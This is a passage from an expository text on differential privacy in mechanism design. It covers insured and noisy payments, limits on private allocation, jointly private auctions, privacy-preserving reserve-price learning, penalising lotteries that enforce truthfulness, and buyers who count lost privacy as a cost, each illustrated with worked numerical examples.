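A cautious buyer may refuse a noisy bill even if it is fair on average. Chen and colleagues considered collecting payments very rarely and scaling them up to compensate. This would reveal little, but they judged it unreasonable to assume that buyers are risk neutral when payments could be enormous. They also suggest charging each buyer the average harm their report would cause others, given a known distribution of values. This charge doesn't depend on the other buyers' reports, so it reveals nothing about them, but honesty is then a buyer's best choice only if the others are honest too.

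Even without noise, the draw is risky for buyers. Dughmi and Peres (2012) show in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* that the auctioneer can remove this risk by acting as an insurer. She sets each buyer's payment to the buyer's value for the drawn outcome minus the buyer's expected payoff. Ada's expected payoff is 0.270, so she pays 0.330 if she wins and receives 0.270 if she loses. If Ada is honest, she is 0.270 ahead either way. A lie would give her an uncertain payoff with a lower average, so even a buyer who dislikes risk does best to be honest. The auctioneer doesn't need to know how cautious each buyer is.

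Insurance makes the leak worse, though. Ada's guaranteed payoff falls steadily from 0.344 if Ben bids 0 to 0.200 if he bids 1, so her bill reveals his exact bid whether she wins or loses. The auctioneer can't guarantee Ada this payoff and also keep her bill private, because a private result with no randomness can't depend on Ben's bid.

She can add noise to the insured bill instead. Honesty remains optimal for cautious buyers, because Dughmi and Peres's proof works for any degree of risk aversion and independent noise affects honest and dishonest buyers alike. But Ben's bid can now change Ada's payment by up to 0.24, so a guarantee of 1 requires about 20 times as much noise as the uninsured bill. Ada then loses money in 16% of draws, compared with 47% under the uninsured bill, though those losses are only a few hundredths each.

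## Scarce goods and results shown only to their owners

Noise can hide what buyers pay more easily than who gets which item. Ordinary differential privacy works well for a result that everybody shares, such as a single posted price. With a million buyers, one bid hardly affects that price, and each buyer can decide privately whether to buy. But an assignment of items has a separate entry for each buyer, and an entry is useful only if it depends heavily on what that buyer wants.

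Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Private Matchings and Allocations*, show that this is a problem even when nothing is scarce. Suppose there are two kinds of item, with enough copies of each for everyone, and each buyer values one kind at 1 and the other at 0. If a buyer who wants kind A gets it with chance p, an ε-differentially private rule must still give the same buyer kind A with a chance of at least p × e^−ε if they want kind B instead. The rule can therefore guarantee a buyer the right kind with a chance of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). Under the best such rule, a buyer has a 47.5% chance of getting the wrong kind at ε = 0.1, 27% at ε = 1 and 5% at ε = 3.

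### A limit on every private assignment

Privacy reduces welfare more when goods are scarce. In *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, Huang and Kannan consider n buyers and n different items, such as oil fields, where each buyer wants one item and values it at most at 1. They prove that if an ε-differentially private rule's expected welfare is within n/10 of the best possible, then e^ε must be at least n − 1.

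In the proof, each buyer values one randomly chosen item at 1 and every other item at 0. Some buyers will want the same item, so even the best assignment satisfies only about 63% of buyers on average. A rule that falls at most n/10 short of that must satisfy more than half, so on average a buyer who wants a given item gets it with probability at least 1/2.

Fewer than half of the items can then go to buyers who don't want them. Each buyer has n − 1 unwanted items, so the average chance of getting any particular one of them is at most 1 / (2(n − 1)). Some buyer is therefore at least n − 1 times as likely to get an item when they want it as when they want something else. Only that buyer's report differs between the two cases, so differential privacy caps the ratio of these two chances at e^ε.

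ε must be at least 2.2 with 10 buyers and at least 4.6 with 100. At 4.6, a rival who thought a statement about a buyer's bid was 50% likely to be true could become 99% sure of it. Adding buyers makes it harder to assign goods privately but easier to set a price privately.

The proof doesn't assume that buyers are honest or that the rule gives them a reason to be, so ε must grow like log n even if the designer doesn't care about truthfulness. That growth is also enough for the exponential mechanism, which the right payments make truthful. Huang and Kannan conclude that truthfulness doesn't require a larger ε.

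Their conclusion concerns the rate of growth, so it doesn't rule out a constant-factor loss. The exponential mechanism's expected loss is at most (2/ε) × ln(n!). With 100 buyers, this bound falls to n/10 only when ε reaches about 73, sixteen times the lower bound. The comparison covers welfare but not the seller's revenue.

Huang and Kannan prove a similar limit for a government that buys highway links to connect k cities. If its expected cost is within k/24 of the minimum, ε must be at least of order log k. In their example, each link is free with probability 1/(2k) and otherwise costs 1. A rule that meets the cost target must pick free links fairly often, but it rarely picks any given costly link, because a network uses only k − 1 of the k(k − 1)/2 possible links. The ratio of these two chances is at least (2k − 1)/48, and differential privacy limits it to e^ε. For 1,000 cities, ε must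 therefore be at least 3.7, but for ten cities the bound does not restrict ε.

The published proof of the highway bound contains two slips. It assumes that there are usually k/3 free links, but the average is only about k/4. A count of k/5 is enough for the argument. Its last line also gives ε of order k, but the ratio gives order log k, as the theorem states.

### Hiding a buyer's report from everyone else

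These limits assume that everyone sees the whole assignment, including each buyer's own entry. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, relaxed that requirement with joint differential privacy. Suppose an auction M sends each buyer a separate result, and write M(b)₋ᵢ for the results of everyone except buyer i. The auction is ε-jointly differentially private if, for every buyer i, every two sets of reports b and b′ that differ only in i's report, and every collection S of possible results for the others,

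Pr[M(b)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(b′)₋ᵢ ∈ S].

Buyer i's result can depend on i's report without limit. The guarantee holds even if all the other buyers pool what they know, as long as i doesn't reveal i's item. In the example with two plentiful kinds of item, the seller can give everyone the kind they want with ε = 0, since no buyer's result depends on anyone else's report.

Joint privacy alone doesn't make lying unprofitable. If a seller with unlimited copies gives one to every bidder and charges each their own bid, joint privacy is perfect, but every buyer bids 0. McSherry and Talwar's cap on the gain from lying doesn't apply, because each buyer's bid sets that buyer's own price.

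The cap on what a buyer can gain by lying holds again if each buyer's own result is the best one available to them given what everyone else gets. A lie can then help a buyer only by changing what the others get, and joint privacy limits that change. If the result is only within α of the best available, the possible gain is roughly ε + α. Kearns and colleagues prove a bound of this form for a service that recommends an action to each person, such as a route to work. If everyone else uses the service and follows its advice, doing the same is within ε + α of a person's best choice. They assume that people can decline to use the service but describe themselves honestly if they do use it. Pai and Roth describe a version in which people can also misreport, and the bound becomes 2ε + α.

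Without privacy, a large number of participants is not enough to make honest reporting the best choice. Pai and Roth describe a crowd in which some people prefer the beach, others prefer the mountains, and everybody prefers company. Suppose 51 people prefer the mountains, 50 prefer the beach, and a service sends everyone to the place that the minority prefers. A mountain lover who reports honestly goes to the beach and gets a payoff of 5. By claiming to prefer the beach, the same person makes the mountains the minority preference, so everyone goes there and the person gets a payoff of 10. One report can therefore decide where everyone goes, even though no single person's trip matters much to the others.

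### An auction run on noisy bid counts

Hsu and colleagues used joint privacy to assign items when there are several identical copies of each kind. They started from an ascending auction by Kelso and Crawford, in which all prices begin at zero. Buyers without an item take turns bidding on the kind that gives them the largest profit at current prices. If there are s copies of a kind, its s most recent bidders hold them, and its price rises by a small step α after every s bids. A buyer who loses a copy to newer bidders can bid again or drop out.

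For example, suppose there are two copies of one item, the step is 0.1, and Ada, Ben and Cal value a copy at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Ada and Ben bid, and the price rises to 0.1. Cal bids and displaces Ada, who bids again and displaces Ben, and so on. After eight bids the price is 0.4, which is more than Cal would pay. Ada and Ben, the two buyers with the highest values, hold the copies.

In the private version, the auctioneer collects everyone's values and simulates this bidding, with four changes:

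1. She keeps a noisy running count of the bids on each kind and publishes the resulting prices.
2. She sets aside some copies of each kind, because an inaccurate count can lead too many buyers to conclude that they hold one.
3. She stops early, once only a small fraction ρ of buyers still want to bid. No buyer then bids more than about 8/(αρ) times, which limits how much one buyer can affect the counts.
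4. She doesn't tell buyers what they have won. Each buyer works it out by replaying their own bids against the published price history.

The running count needs little noise because the auctioneer groups bids into blocks and adds noise to each block's total. To get the count after 14 turns, she sums the noisy totals for turns 1 to 8, 9 to 12 and 13 to 14. Over a million turns, each bid enters only about 20 blocks, and she never has to sum more than about 20 block totals. If she instead added fresh noise to every running count, a single early bid could affect a million published numbers, and she would need far more noise to hide it.

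Replaying the bids protects privacy by what Hsu and colleagues call the billboard lemma. If a public message is ε-differentially private and each buyer computes a result from that message and their own data, the results together are ε-jointly private. Ben's report can affect Ada's result only through the message. The auctioneer therefore needs no secret channel to send results, although buyers still need one to submit their values.

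### How many copies it takes

Hsu and colleagues prove that when n buyers want one item each, total welfare is, with high probability, within αn of the best possible. The guarantee requires the number of copies of each kind of item to be at least of order 1/(α³ε), multiplied by powers of logarithms of the number of buyers and kinds. Halving the allowed loss takes eight times as many copies, halving ε takes twice as many, and adding buyers barely changes the requirement.

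The constants are too large for this guarantee to apply to any real market. For a loss of 0.1 per buyer, ε = 1, ten kinds of item and a 1% chance of failure, the formula requires at least 400 billion copies of each kind. The theorem also assumes more buyers than copies of each kind, because otherwise everyone can have their favourite. The formula covers the worst case, so the auction may do well with far fewer copies, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

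The auction also handles buyers who want several items, provided that a higher price for one item never makes a buyer drop another whose price hasn't changed. A buyer who wants a left and a right shoe as a pair fails this condition. When buyers want several items, the possible loss grows with the total number of items instead of the number of buyers.

The prices only coordinate the assignment, and nobody pays them. A buyer who exaggerates can therefore stay in the bidding longer and get a copy for free, as Ada could in the sale without payments. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge giving up "certain incentive properties" to get high welfare. If buyers paid the final prices, exaggerating would cost them money, and most honest buyers would hold an item within α of their best choice at those prices. A fraction ρ of buyers could still end up without an item they would have paid for.

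### When each item has a single copy

An auction in which every item is unique can't be both efficient and jointly private. Suppose Ada values one of two items at 1 and the other at 0, and Ben values one of them at 0.25. If they want different items, an efficient auction gives both what they want. If they want the same one, Ada gets it. Ben can therefore tell which item Ada wants by checking whether he got his.

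Hsu and colleagues build a market out of such pairs. They prove that, when ε is below 0.1 and the market is large, no jointly private rule can reliably keep the welfare loss below n/32 if each item has one copy. For s copies they use s spies, and the limit becomes n / (16s(s + 1)), which is less than 0.06% of n for ten copies. The supply actually needed lies somewhere between what this limit implies and the enormous supplies in the positive result.

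When there is only one copy of each item, even the prices reveal private information. Suppose two buyers both value one item at 1 and the other at 0. Only one buyer can have the valuable item, so a price that leaves both content must be close to 1, while the price of the other item must be close to 0. These prices reveal what the pair wanted. Large supplies avoid this because each price then depends on many buyers.

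### When today's bid sets tomorrow's price

Buyers who return may also lie to influence later prices. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) gives an example in which a seller offers one copy a day to one buyer, who gets it by bidding at least the day's price. The price is 0.5 on the first day and, after that, whatever single price would have earned the most from all earlier bids.

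A buyer with a value of 0.4 who faces a price of 0.5 loses nothing by bidding 0 instead of 0.4, and the second day's price is then 0 instead of 0.4. Even a buyer who wants the copy does better by bidding exactly the posted price than by revealing a higher value. As a result, prices can drift towards zero.

Huang and colleagues have the seller keep a noisy running total of what each possible price would have earned, using the same block method as the bid counts. Each day she charges the price with the highest noisy total. These totals are the only information she carries forward, and they are (ε, δ)-differentially private in the bids. On a small fraction of days she draws a price at random, so that a buyer who bids far from their value sometimes misses a good purchase.

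Even if the whole sequence of prices is private, it does not follow that one lie changes little. If a buyer lies on Monday, Tuesday's price changes slightly, and Tuesday's buyer may respond with a different bid. The histories with and without the lie then differ in many bids and are no longer adjacent. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only the noisy totals at the end of Monday. Later buyers see nothing of Monday's sale, so their strategies are the same whether or not Monday's buyer lied. Everything afterwards is a computation on the totals, which cannot weaken their privacy.

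A lie can raise a buyer's expected future payoff by a factor of at most e^ε, plus about ε. Suppose a buyer takes part on at most ten days and can earn at most 1 on each. At ε = 0.001, a lie on the first day adds at most about 0.01 to expected future earnings, which could be as high as 9.

Because prices are occasionally random, a buyer who bids more than 2α away from their value loses at least α³/2 on average that day. If ε is small enough, this loss outweighs any future gain, so buyers keep their bids within 2α of their values. The seller's total loss, compared with the best fixed price, is then of order α per day. To reach α = 0.05 with buyers who come at most ten times, the theorem requires about 1.6 million sales, ignoring logarithmic factors. Advertising exchanges handle that many, unlike governments selling radio licences. The same rate holds if the seller sees only whether the buyer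 bought.

The theorem requires each buyer to take part in only a small share of the sales or to care less about later payoffs than earlier ones. Amin and colleagues showed earlier that no pricing method can do well against a fully patient buyer who comes every day.

When several buyers compete each day, a buyer can also gain from a lie that changes what rivals see that day, and so how they bid later. Huang and colleagues therefore use the matching auction by Hsu and colleagues to pick candidate buyers and an approximate market price. Each candidate can buy a copy at that price or the seller's minimum, whichever is higher. Buyers see only their own results, and joint privacy limits what those results reveal. The required supply is again so large that, at α = 0.1 and with buyers who come at most ten times, copies are scarce only if more than about 10 million buyers arrive each day.

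*Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees* (Abernethy, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) describes a seller who learns a complete auction instead of a single minimum price. She keeps a differentially private estimate of how the bids of each group of buyers are distributed. Each round, she uses it to calculate virtual values and runs the auction that would earn the most if the estimate were correct. That auction is exactly truthful for the round, so a buyer can gain from misreporting only by influencing later estimates.

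A buyer who takes part in at most k of the T rounds and has values up to h can gain at most k × h × ε × (2 + 1/T) by lying if the others are honest. A buyer who enters ten auctions for items worth up to £100 each could therefore gain at most about £20 at ε = 0.01, out of a possible £1,000. As the rounds go on, the seller's average revenue approaches the most she could earn if she knew the true distributions, apart from a small loss from rounding bids.

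This design keeps the seller's stored estimate private but not the results of each round, so it uses privacy to discourage manipulation but does not protect the bidders from one another.

It also leaves open what happens if buyers change their behaviour after seeing a rival's bid reflected in their own results. Abernethy and colleagues offer a second design for that case. It makes each round's allocations and payments jointly private and sometimes runs a rule that penalises understated bids. They prove that buyers bid close to their values in equilibrium, and that revenue comes within a small constant of the best possible. The proof assumes that the spread of equilibrium bids changes little from one round to the next. Abernethy and colleagues warn that a slight change in the auction between rounds can make the best bid jump.

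### Recent work on private allocation and pricing

All of these auctions need a seller whom buyers trust with their true values. Under local differential privacy, each buyer adds noise before sharing anything. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) compares this approach with joint privacy when requests arrive one at a time. A locally private method also satisfies joint privacy if a central allocator runs it, so local privacy can't permit a better worst-case guarantee. Local privacy can also be much less accurate. If 10,000 buyers each add noise suited to ε = 1 to a yes-or-no answer about whether they want an item, the total has a standard deviation of about 141. If a trusted auctioneer adds the noise once, the standard deviation is about 1.4. *Prophet Inequalities under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) studies local privacy for a seller who must accept or reject offers as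 they arrive.

Other recent work changes where the seller's information comes from. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes that work following Hsu and colleagues assumes people's values are known in advance, and it compares ways of learning those values under joint privacy. Its motivating case is programmes that target aid. Since people no longer submit a bid, they might instead try to influence the data behind the predictions. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025) considers sellers who learn prices that vary with the circumstances of each sale, when buyers may bid strategically.

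## Adding a small chance of a rule that penalises lies

Payments can make honesty exactly optimal, but some decisions can't involve money. Roth (2011), in *Differential Privacy and Mechanism Design*, gives elections, public works and organ transplants as examples. Nissim and colleagues designed a method that rewards honesty without payments. Most of the time the organiser uses the exponential mechanism, under which a participant gains very little by lying. With a small probability q she instead uses a penalising rule, which leaves anyone who lies worse off. If q is large enough, the risk of the penalty outweighs the gain from lying.

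Under the penalising rule, the organiser draws an outcome at random without looking at the reports. She then makes each person respond to it in the way that would suit them best if their report were true. In a sale of digital copies, she draws a price at random. Everyone who reported a value of at least that price must buy, and nobody else can. Honest buyers would have made the same choice, so the compulsion does not harm them.

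A small chance of using the penalising rule removes the dominant lie in the earlier example with prices of 0.5 and 1. Suppose the two possible values are 0.6 and 1.1, ε is 0.1, and 100 buyers all have the high value. Under the exponential mechanism, announcing the low value gains a buyer at most 0.00625, whatever the others announce. Under the penalising rule, the price is 1 half the time, and a high-value buyer who announced 0.6 then misses a profit of 0.1, so the lie costs 0.05 on average. Honesty is every buyer's best choice once q, the chance of using the penalising rule, reaches 1/9. The seller then earns 0.94 per buyer, compared with 0.54 if everyone lies under the exponential mechanism alone.

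### How large q must be

Let g be the smallest average loss that any lie causes under the penalising rule, and suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. By McSherry and Talwar's cap, a lie gains at most e^ε − 1 under the exponential mechanism, which the organiser uses with probability 1 − q. The lie therefore raises the expected payoff by at most (1 − q) × (e^ε − 1) − q × g. Honesty is optimal if

q × g ≥ (1 − q) × (e^ε − 1), or equivalently q ≥ (e^ε − 1) / (g + e^ε − 1).

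With ε = 0.01 and g = 0.1, q must be at least 0.01005 / 0.11005, or about 0.09. At that minimum, the organiser ignores the reports in about one decision in eleven. Nissim and colleagues use the simpler condition q × g ≥ 2ε, which is sufficient but requires q to be at least 0.2. At q = 0.2, every lie lowers the liar's expected payoff by at least 0.012, but random outcomes are more common.

When ε is small, q is roughly ε / (ε + g), so it depends on the ratio of ε to g. If both are 0.01, about half of all decisions are random. The condition can also require a much larger q than a particular sale needs. In the example with 100 buyers, where no payoff exceeds 0.6, it requires a q of 0.56, although 1/9 would be enough.

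### Why the rule restricts what people do

If people could respond freely to an outcome that ignored their reports, a liar would do as well as an honest person, and g would be zero. The penalty comes entirely from restricting how people can respond, which Nissim and colleagues call imposition.

In one of their examples, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes, and each worker will attend their favourite of the two. Suppose a worker's first choice is worth 1, their second 2/3 and their third 1/3. If the government picks the pair with the highest total reported value, a worker might rank their second choice last to help get their first choice picked. Under the penalising rule, the government picks a pair at random and assigns each worker to whichever of the two they ranked higher. A worker who swapped their second and third choices gets the wrong programme whenever those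 two are picked. This happens a third of the time and the worker loses 1/3 in value, so g is 1/9. At ε = 0.01, q must be at least 8.3%.

Nissim and colleagues argue that imposition is already common, since people can't refuse a tax or an auction payment after they see the result. But the restriction is harmless to honest people only if their reports are still accurate when it applies. A worker who ranked the programmes carelessly, or whose circumstances have changed, suffers the same penalty as a liar. The government must also be willing to hold workers to their programmes even when the workers, and perhaps the government itself, would rather change them.

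A small chance of a penalising rule isn't enough on its own to deter lying. In a variant of another of their examples, each of 100 buyers values a copy at 0.005 or 1.1, and the seller can charge 0.005 or 1. Suppose that, instead of using the exponential mechanism, she normally charges whichever price would raise more revenue according to the reports. If everyone reports the low value, the price is 0.005. A high-value buyer who then reported honestly would push the price up to 1 and make 0.1 instead of 1.095. Under the penalising rule, a liar loses only 0.05 on average, so q would have to be about 95% to make honesty worthwhile. The exponential mechanism keeps the gain from lying small enough for a rare penalty to deter it.

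### Choosing hospital sites

Suppose people live along a road of length 1 and a planner wants to minimise their total distance to the nearest hospital. With one hospital, she can build at the median reported home, which is truthful and minimises total distance. Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, proves that the exponential mechanism isn't truthful even for this easy problem, at any ε. The problem is harder with two hospitals. Nissim and colleagues cite a truthful rule that uses no money, but it only guarantees a total distance of at most four times the minimum.

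Their penalising rule places the hospitals at random and sends each person to the one nearest their reported home. Suppose homes and hospitals can be at 11 evenly spaced points, so two hospitals have 121 possible placements. For each lie, at least one placement makes the liar travel an extra 0.1. If the planner draws all placements with equal probability, the guaranteed g is only 0.1/121, or about 0.0008. At ε = 0.001, the condition requires a q of about 55%.

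She can do much better by drawing only placements that penalise lies. She picks one of the ten pairs of adjacent points at random and builds a hospital at each point. For any lie, one of the ten pairs has a hospital at the person's true home and the other one step away in the direction of the false address. When that pair is drawn, the liar has to use the hospital one step away, so g is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and q falls to about 9%. Nissim and colleagues also considered letting one randomly chosen person decide everything. This is truthful too, but the penalty shrinks as the population grows, because each person is less likely to be chosen.

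If people can live anywhere along the road, lies can be arbitrarily small, so no positive g is a lower bound on the loss from every lie. A false address at a distance d from the true one gains a person at most 2εd under the exponential mechanism. For all but the smallest lies, it loses them at least d²/(8M) under a penalising rule that picks the gap between the hospitals at random from M sizes. People therefore don't benefit from large lies, but they might from small ones. With k hospitals and a large population n, Nissim and colleagues prove that the average distance exceeds the minimum by at most 32 × √(k + 1) × ln n / n^(1/3). For two hospitals, this bound is less than the length of the road only if n exceeds about 1.6 billion.

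### Balancing ε and q

The lottery also provides the method for choosing ε that Nissim and colleagues had found missing, because ε now affects the loss in two ways. Let the score be the average payoff of n people, let N be the number of possible outcomes, and suppose one report can change the score by at most d/n. Under the exponential mechanism, the average loss per person is at most (4d / nε) × ln(nεN / 2d), which falls as ε rises. The penalising rule costs at most q = 2ε/g, even if its outcomes are worthless to everybody, and this rises with ε. Setting ε to √(g × d × ln(gnN / 2d) / n) gives a total loss per person of at most

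6 × √(d × ln(gnN / 2d) / (gn)).

Apart from the logarithm, the loss shrinks like 1/√n. In the retraining example, d is 1, g is 1/9 and N is 3.

| Workers | ε | q | Limit on the loss per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0091 | 16% | 0.49 |
| 1 million | 0.0012 | 2.1% | 0.062 |
| 100 million | 0.00014 | 0.24% | 0.0073 |

The limit is very loose here. With 10,000 workers and the same ε, the exponential mechanism's expected loss is at most (2/ε) × ln 3, or about 242 in total and 0.024 per worker. A random pair of programmes gives each worker 8/9 on average, so the penalising rule loses at most 1/9 per worker when it applies. The exact condition requires a q of only 7.6%. The combined loss is therefore at most about 0.03 per worker, compared with the limit of 0.49.

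### What happens to privacy

The lottery no longer has the ε guarantee if other people can see what the penalising rule makes each buyer do. Suppose Ada is one of the 100 buyers in the sale with prices of 0.5 and 1, where q is 1/9. The result "the penalising rule applied, the price was 1, and Ada had to buy" has a probability of 1/18, or 5.6%, if she announces the high value, and 0 if she announces the low one. The ratio is infinite, so no finite ε can bound it. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the method as sacrificing differential privacy to get exact truthfulness.

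The lottery still satisfies a weaker guarantee, (ε, δ)-privacy with δ = q, because the penalising rule can add at most q to the probability of any set of results. This guarantee is poor at δ = 0.09. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* suggests values of δ like e^−n, and even a δ of 1/n would allow an auctioneer to publish one randomly chosen buyer's report in full. In the table, δ is 0.021 for a million workers, about 20,000 times 1/n.

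Better tuning can't bring δ close to zero, because truthfulness requires the outcome to change visibly when someone lies. The penalising rule must lower a liar's utility by g on average and can never lower it by more than 1, so it must treat a liar differently from an honest person with a probability of at least g. Because an observer can see this difference, δ must be at least q × g. The condition for truthfulness makes q × g at least (1 − q) × (e^ε − 1), which is about 0.009 when ε is 0.01 and q is 0.09.

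The leak is partial, since a forced purchase at a price of 1 shows only that Ada reported at least 1. But when the penalising rule applies, it exposes every buyer at once. Purchases under the exponential mechanism can also reveal values, although a buyer there can hide a high value by not buying.

Keeping each buyer's restriction between that buyer and the seller removes the loss of privacy. The price remains ε-private, because mixing in a draw that ignores the reports can only bring the probabilities closer together. Each restriction depends only on the public result and that buyer's own report, so the whole lottery is ε-jointly private by the billboard lemma of Hsu and colleagues. A planner assigning patients to hospitals could keep the original ε by showing each patient only their own assignment.

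This doesn't work if people need each other's information to know what an item is worth to them. Nissim and colleagues give the example of fire insurance for flats, where every owner in a building knows something about a shared risk. In such cases, their method publishes all the reports so that owners can work out the insurance's value to them. Publishing the reports gives up privacy entirely, and honesty is an owner's best choice only if the others are honest too.

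### Where the lottery beats payments

The lottery is most useful when money is unavailable, many people take part, there are few possible outcomes, and the organiser can control how people use the chosen outcome. It also allows objectives that Huang and Kannan's payments don't cover, such as revenue or a measure of inequality, as long as any one report barely changes the score.

A single-item auction that aims to maximise revenue fails this requirement. If every buyer values the item at 0, the seller can earn at most 0, but if one buyer's value rises to 1, the maximum rises to 1, however many buyers there are. Nissim and colleagues note that such extreme cases are rare when values are spread evenly, and suggest, without testing it, that a privacy method based on typical sensitivity might help.

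They also list matching problems and auctions of many units among the difficult cases, because the number of outcomes grows too quickly. For 100 oil fields and 100 companies, the logarithm of the number of assignments is about 364, so the limit on the loss per company is greater than 1 and guarantees nothing. Small groups are also a problem, since with g = 0.1 the theorem needs about 500 people to apply, whereas the integral payment makes honesty optimal for Ada and Ben alone.

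Payments also let the auctioneer loosen privacy, because they make honesty optimal at every ε. In the lottery, a larger ε increases the gain from lying, so q has to rise too.

Even for digital copies, the random-sampling auction by Balcan and colleagues is a better choice than the lottery if the seller wants only exact truthfulness. Its loss per buyer is about 1/√n, while the lottery's is of order √(m² × ln(n/m) / n) when prices are restricted to multiples of 1/m. The random-sampling auction also needs no list of prices and never sets a price without regard to the bids.

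## Buyers who count lost privacy as a cost

Payments and penalties can make honesty optimal for buyers who care only about the item and its price, but buyers who also want to keep their values secret may still lie. In the second-price auction with bids of 100, 10 and 1, Ben loses and gets a payoff of zero whether he bids 10 or 0. But if he bids 10, the price reveals his value. Nissim and Xiao point out in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* that a buyer in this position may misreport or stay out of the auction.

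Xiao showed that buyers who value privacy may still have a reason to lie in a truthful auction that is differentially private. A truthful rule guarantees that lying brings no gain, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Differential privacy keeps any loss small, so even a slight concern for privacy may outweigh it.

### A hospital that gives residents a reason to lie

Suppose a planner will build a hospital at one of 11 evenly spaced points along a road of length 1. Ten thousand residents live at point 0 and one lives at 0.7. The planner counts the reported homes at each point and adds a random whole number between 0 and 326, usually close to 163, to each count. She then builds at the median location under the altered counts. This rule is truthful and differentially private, with ε = 0.2 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

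The planner also publishes the altered counts so that other agencies can use them. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, which already covers the counts, but it gives the resident at 0.7 a reason to lie. She can't move the hospital, because the other ten points total at most 3,261 people in the altered counts, while point 0 has at least 10,000. But her report does affect the published counts. The count at 0.7 is above 163 with probability 52.5% if she is honest and 47.5% if she claims to live at 0. An observer who knows everyone else's home, and thinks she is equally likely to live at either point, becomes 52.5% sure that she lives at 0.7 after seeing a count above 163. If she claims to live at 0 wherever she lives, the observer learns nothing about her address and the hospital's location doesn't change.

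Xiao proves a general version for n residents and about √n points. If everyone else lives at 0 and n is large enough, always reporting 0 adds at most e^(−(1 − e^−ε)² × n) to a resident's expected distance. With a million residents and ε = 0.1, that is less than 10^−3900, while the published counts still leak an amount of order ε, so almost any concern for privacy outweighs the added distance.

The example is lopsided, but agencies commonly collect data for one decision and then publish them for other uses. Xiao also proves that any summary accurate enough to answer a rich set of counting questions must leak a lot about someone in either the actual data set or one close to it.

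### Turning a truthful rule into a private one

Xiao needed a new rule for placing the hospital because the exponential mechanism isn't truthful for this problem. Suppose the hospital can go anywhere on a road from 0 to 1, and one resident lives at 0 and another at 2/3. At ε = 2, the second resident's expected distance to the hospital is 0.284 if she reports honestly and 0.278 if she claims to live at 1. Her lie makes the total reported distance the same for every location, so the draw no longer favours locations between 0 and 2/3 over those between 2/3 and 1.

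Xiao's conversion starts from a rule that is already truthful, such as building at the median, and keeps it truthful:

1. Count how many people gave each possible report.
2. Draw noise for each count, with the chance of a whole number k proportional to e^(−ε|k|). If any draw is further from zero than a limit τ, replace all the draws with zero.
3. Add τ to every count, so that no count is negative.
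4. Run the original rule on the altered counts.

For any draw of the noise, the original rule runs on the real reports plus those of a fixed set of imaginary participants. A truthful rule makes honesty optimal whatever the others report, so it still does when some of the others are imaginary. Xiao warns that rounding negative counts up to zero, a common alternative to the third step, doesn't seem to preserve truthfulness, because the rounding could erase a real report.

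Changing one report lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. Each change can alter probabilities by a factor of up to e^ε, so the guarantee is 2ε, with a small δ for the rare large draws. If the original rule was perfectly efficient, the conversion lowers welfare by at most 4 × τ × the number of possible reports. The table shows this limit at ε = 0.1 and δ of one in a million, assuming no outcome is worth more than 1 to anybody.

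| What people report | Possible reports | τ | Limit on the total loss | Limit per person, 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 11 points on a road | 11 | 163 | 7,172 | 0.007 |
| A value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 | 101 | 185 | 74,740 | 0.075 |
| One of 11 values for each of three options | 1,331 | 211 | 1,123,364 | 1.12 |

The limit in the last row guarantees nothing. The conversion adds about τ imaginary people for each possible report, so 1,331 possible reports add about 281,000. If residents rated each of 20 hospital sites as good or bad, there would be more than a million possible reports. The conversion therefore needs few possible reports, or values that the designer can round to a coarse grid.

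Combined with VCG, the conversion hides the outcome and the list of what each possible report would cost. It doesn't hide who paid what, so Xiao assumes that payments travel through a secure channel. Huang and Kannan's method doesn't have the conversion's limit on the number of possible reports, but it requires payments, while the conversion also works without them.

### What lost privacy costs

For a buyer who cares about privacy, the total payoff is the payoff from the sale minus a cost for what the result reveals about her. This cost depends on the auction rule as well as the result. The announcement that Ada won reveals something about her value for the item if the bids determined the winner, but nothing if the auctioneer would have given her the item regardless.

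The simplest model sets the cost equal to c × ε, where c is the buyer's price per unit of ε. Ghosh and Roth use it in *Selling Privacy at Auction*. They argue that an ε-differentially private rule can lower anyone's expected future payoff by at most a fraction of about ε. At ε = 0.01, someone with £50,000 of future income at stake could lose at most about £500. Pai and Roth point out that this argument gives only an upper limit on the cost. The outcome that reveals the most may be very unlikely, and a buyer's actual loss may be close to zero.

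An early version of Xiao's paper measured lost privacy by mutual information, the average amount that the result reveals about the buyer's private information. Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2014) object to this measure in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* with an example. Bob is equally likely to prefer rye or wholewheat and wants to hide his preference from Alice, who is making his sandwich. If he answers honestly, the mutual information is one bit, the maximum. If he answers by tossing a coin, it is zero. But Alice can't see how he chose his answer, and in both cases she hears "rye" half the time. The measure therefore gives different privacy losses for two cases that Alice can't tell apart.

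In practice, buyers can't calculate the exact cost of their lost privacy, because it depends on what insurers, competitors and later auctioneers will do with the result and on what everybody else reported. Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky therefore ask only that each person know an upper limit on the cost, c × ε. A designer who knows only this limit can't use the fear of lost privacy to deter lies, since the actual cost might be zero.

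Chen and colleagues set a separate limit on the privacy cost of each result. They take the result's highest and lowest probabilities over all the reports a buyer could make, holding the others' reports fixed, and assume the cost is small when the ratio of the two is close to 1. A simple version of their limit is c times the logarithm of this ratio. In the sale to Ada and Ben at ε = 2, Ada's chance of winning ranges from 37.8% to 62.2% depending on her bid. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.5, so her cost is at most 0.5c, half of what the sale's guarantee of 1 would allow.

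This model assumes that a result which barely changes other people's beliefs does little harm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in belief can sometimes do a lot of harm, for example by moving a job candidate from first to second place. Nissim and Xiao note that a limit of c × ε does cover harm from sudden changes like this one. The model ignores what observers can infer about one person from information about others. If an observer knows that everyone in a precinct supports the same candidate, the winner's name reveals every vote there.

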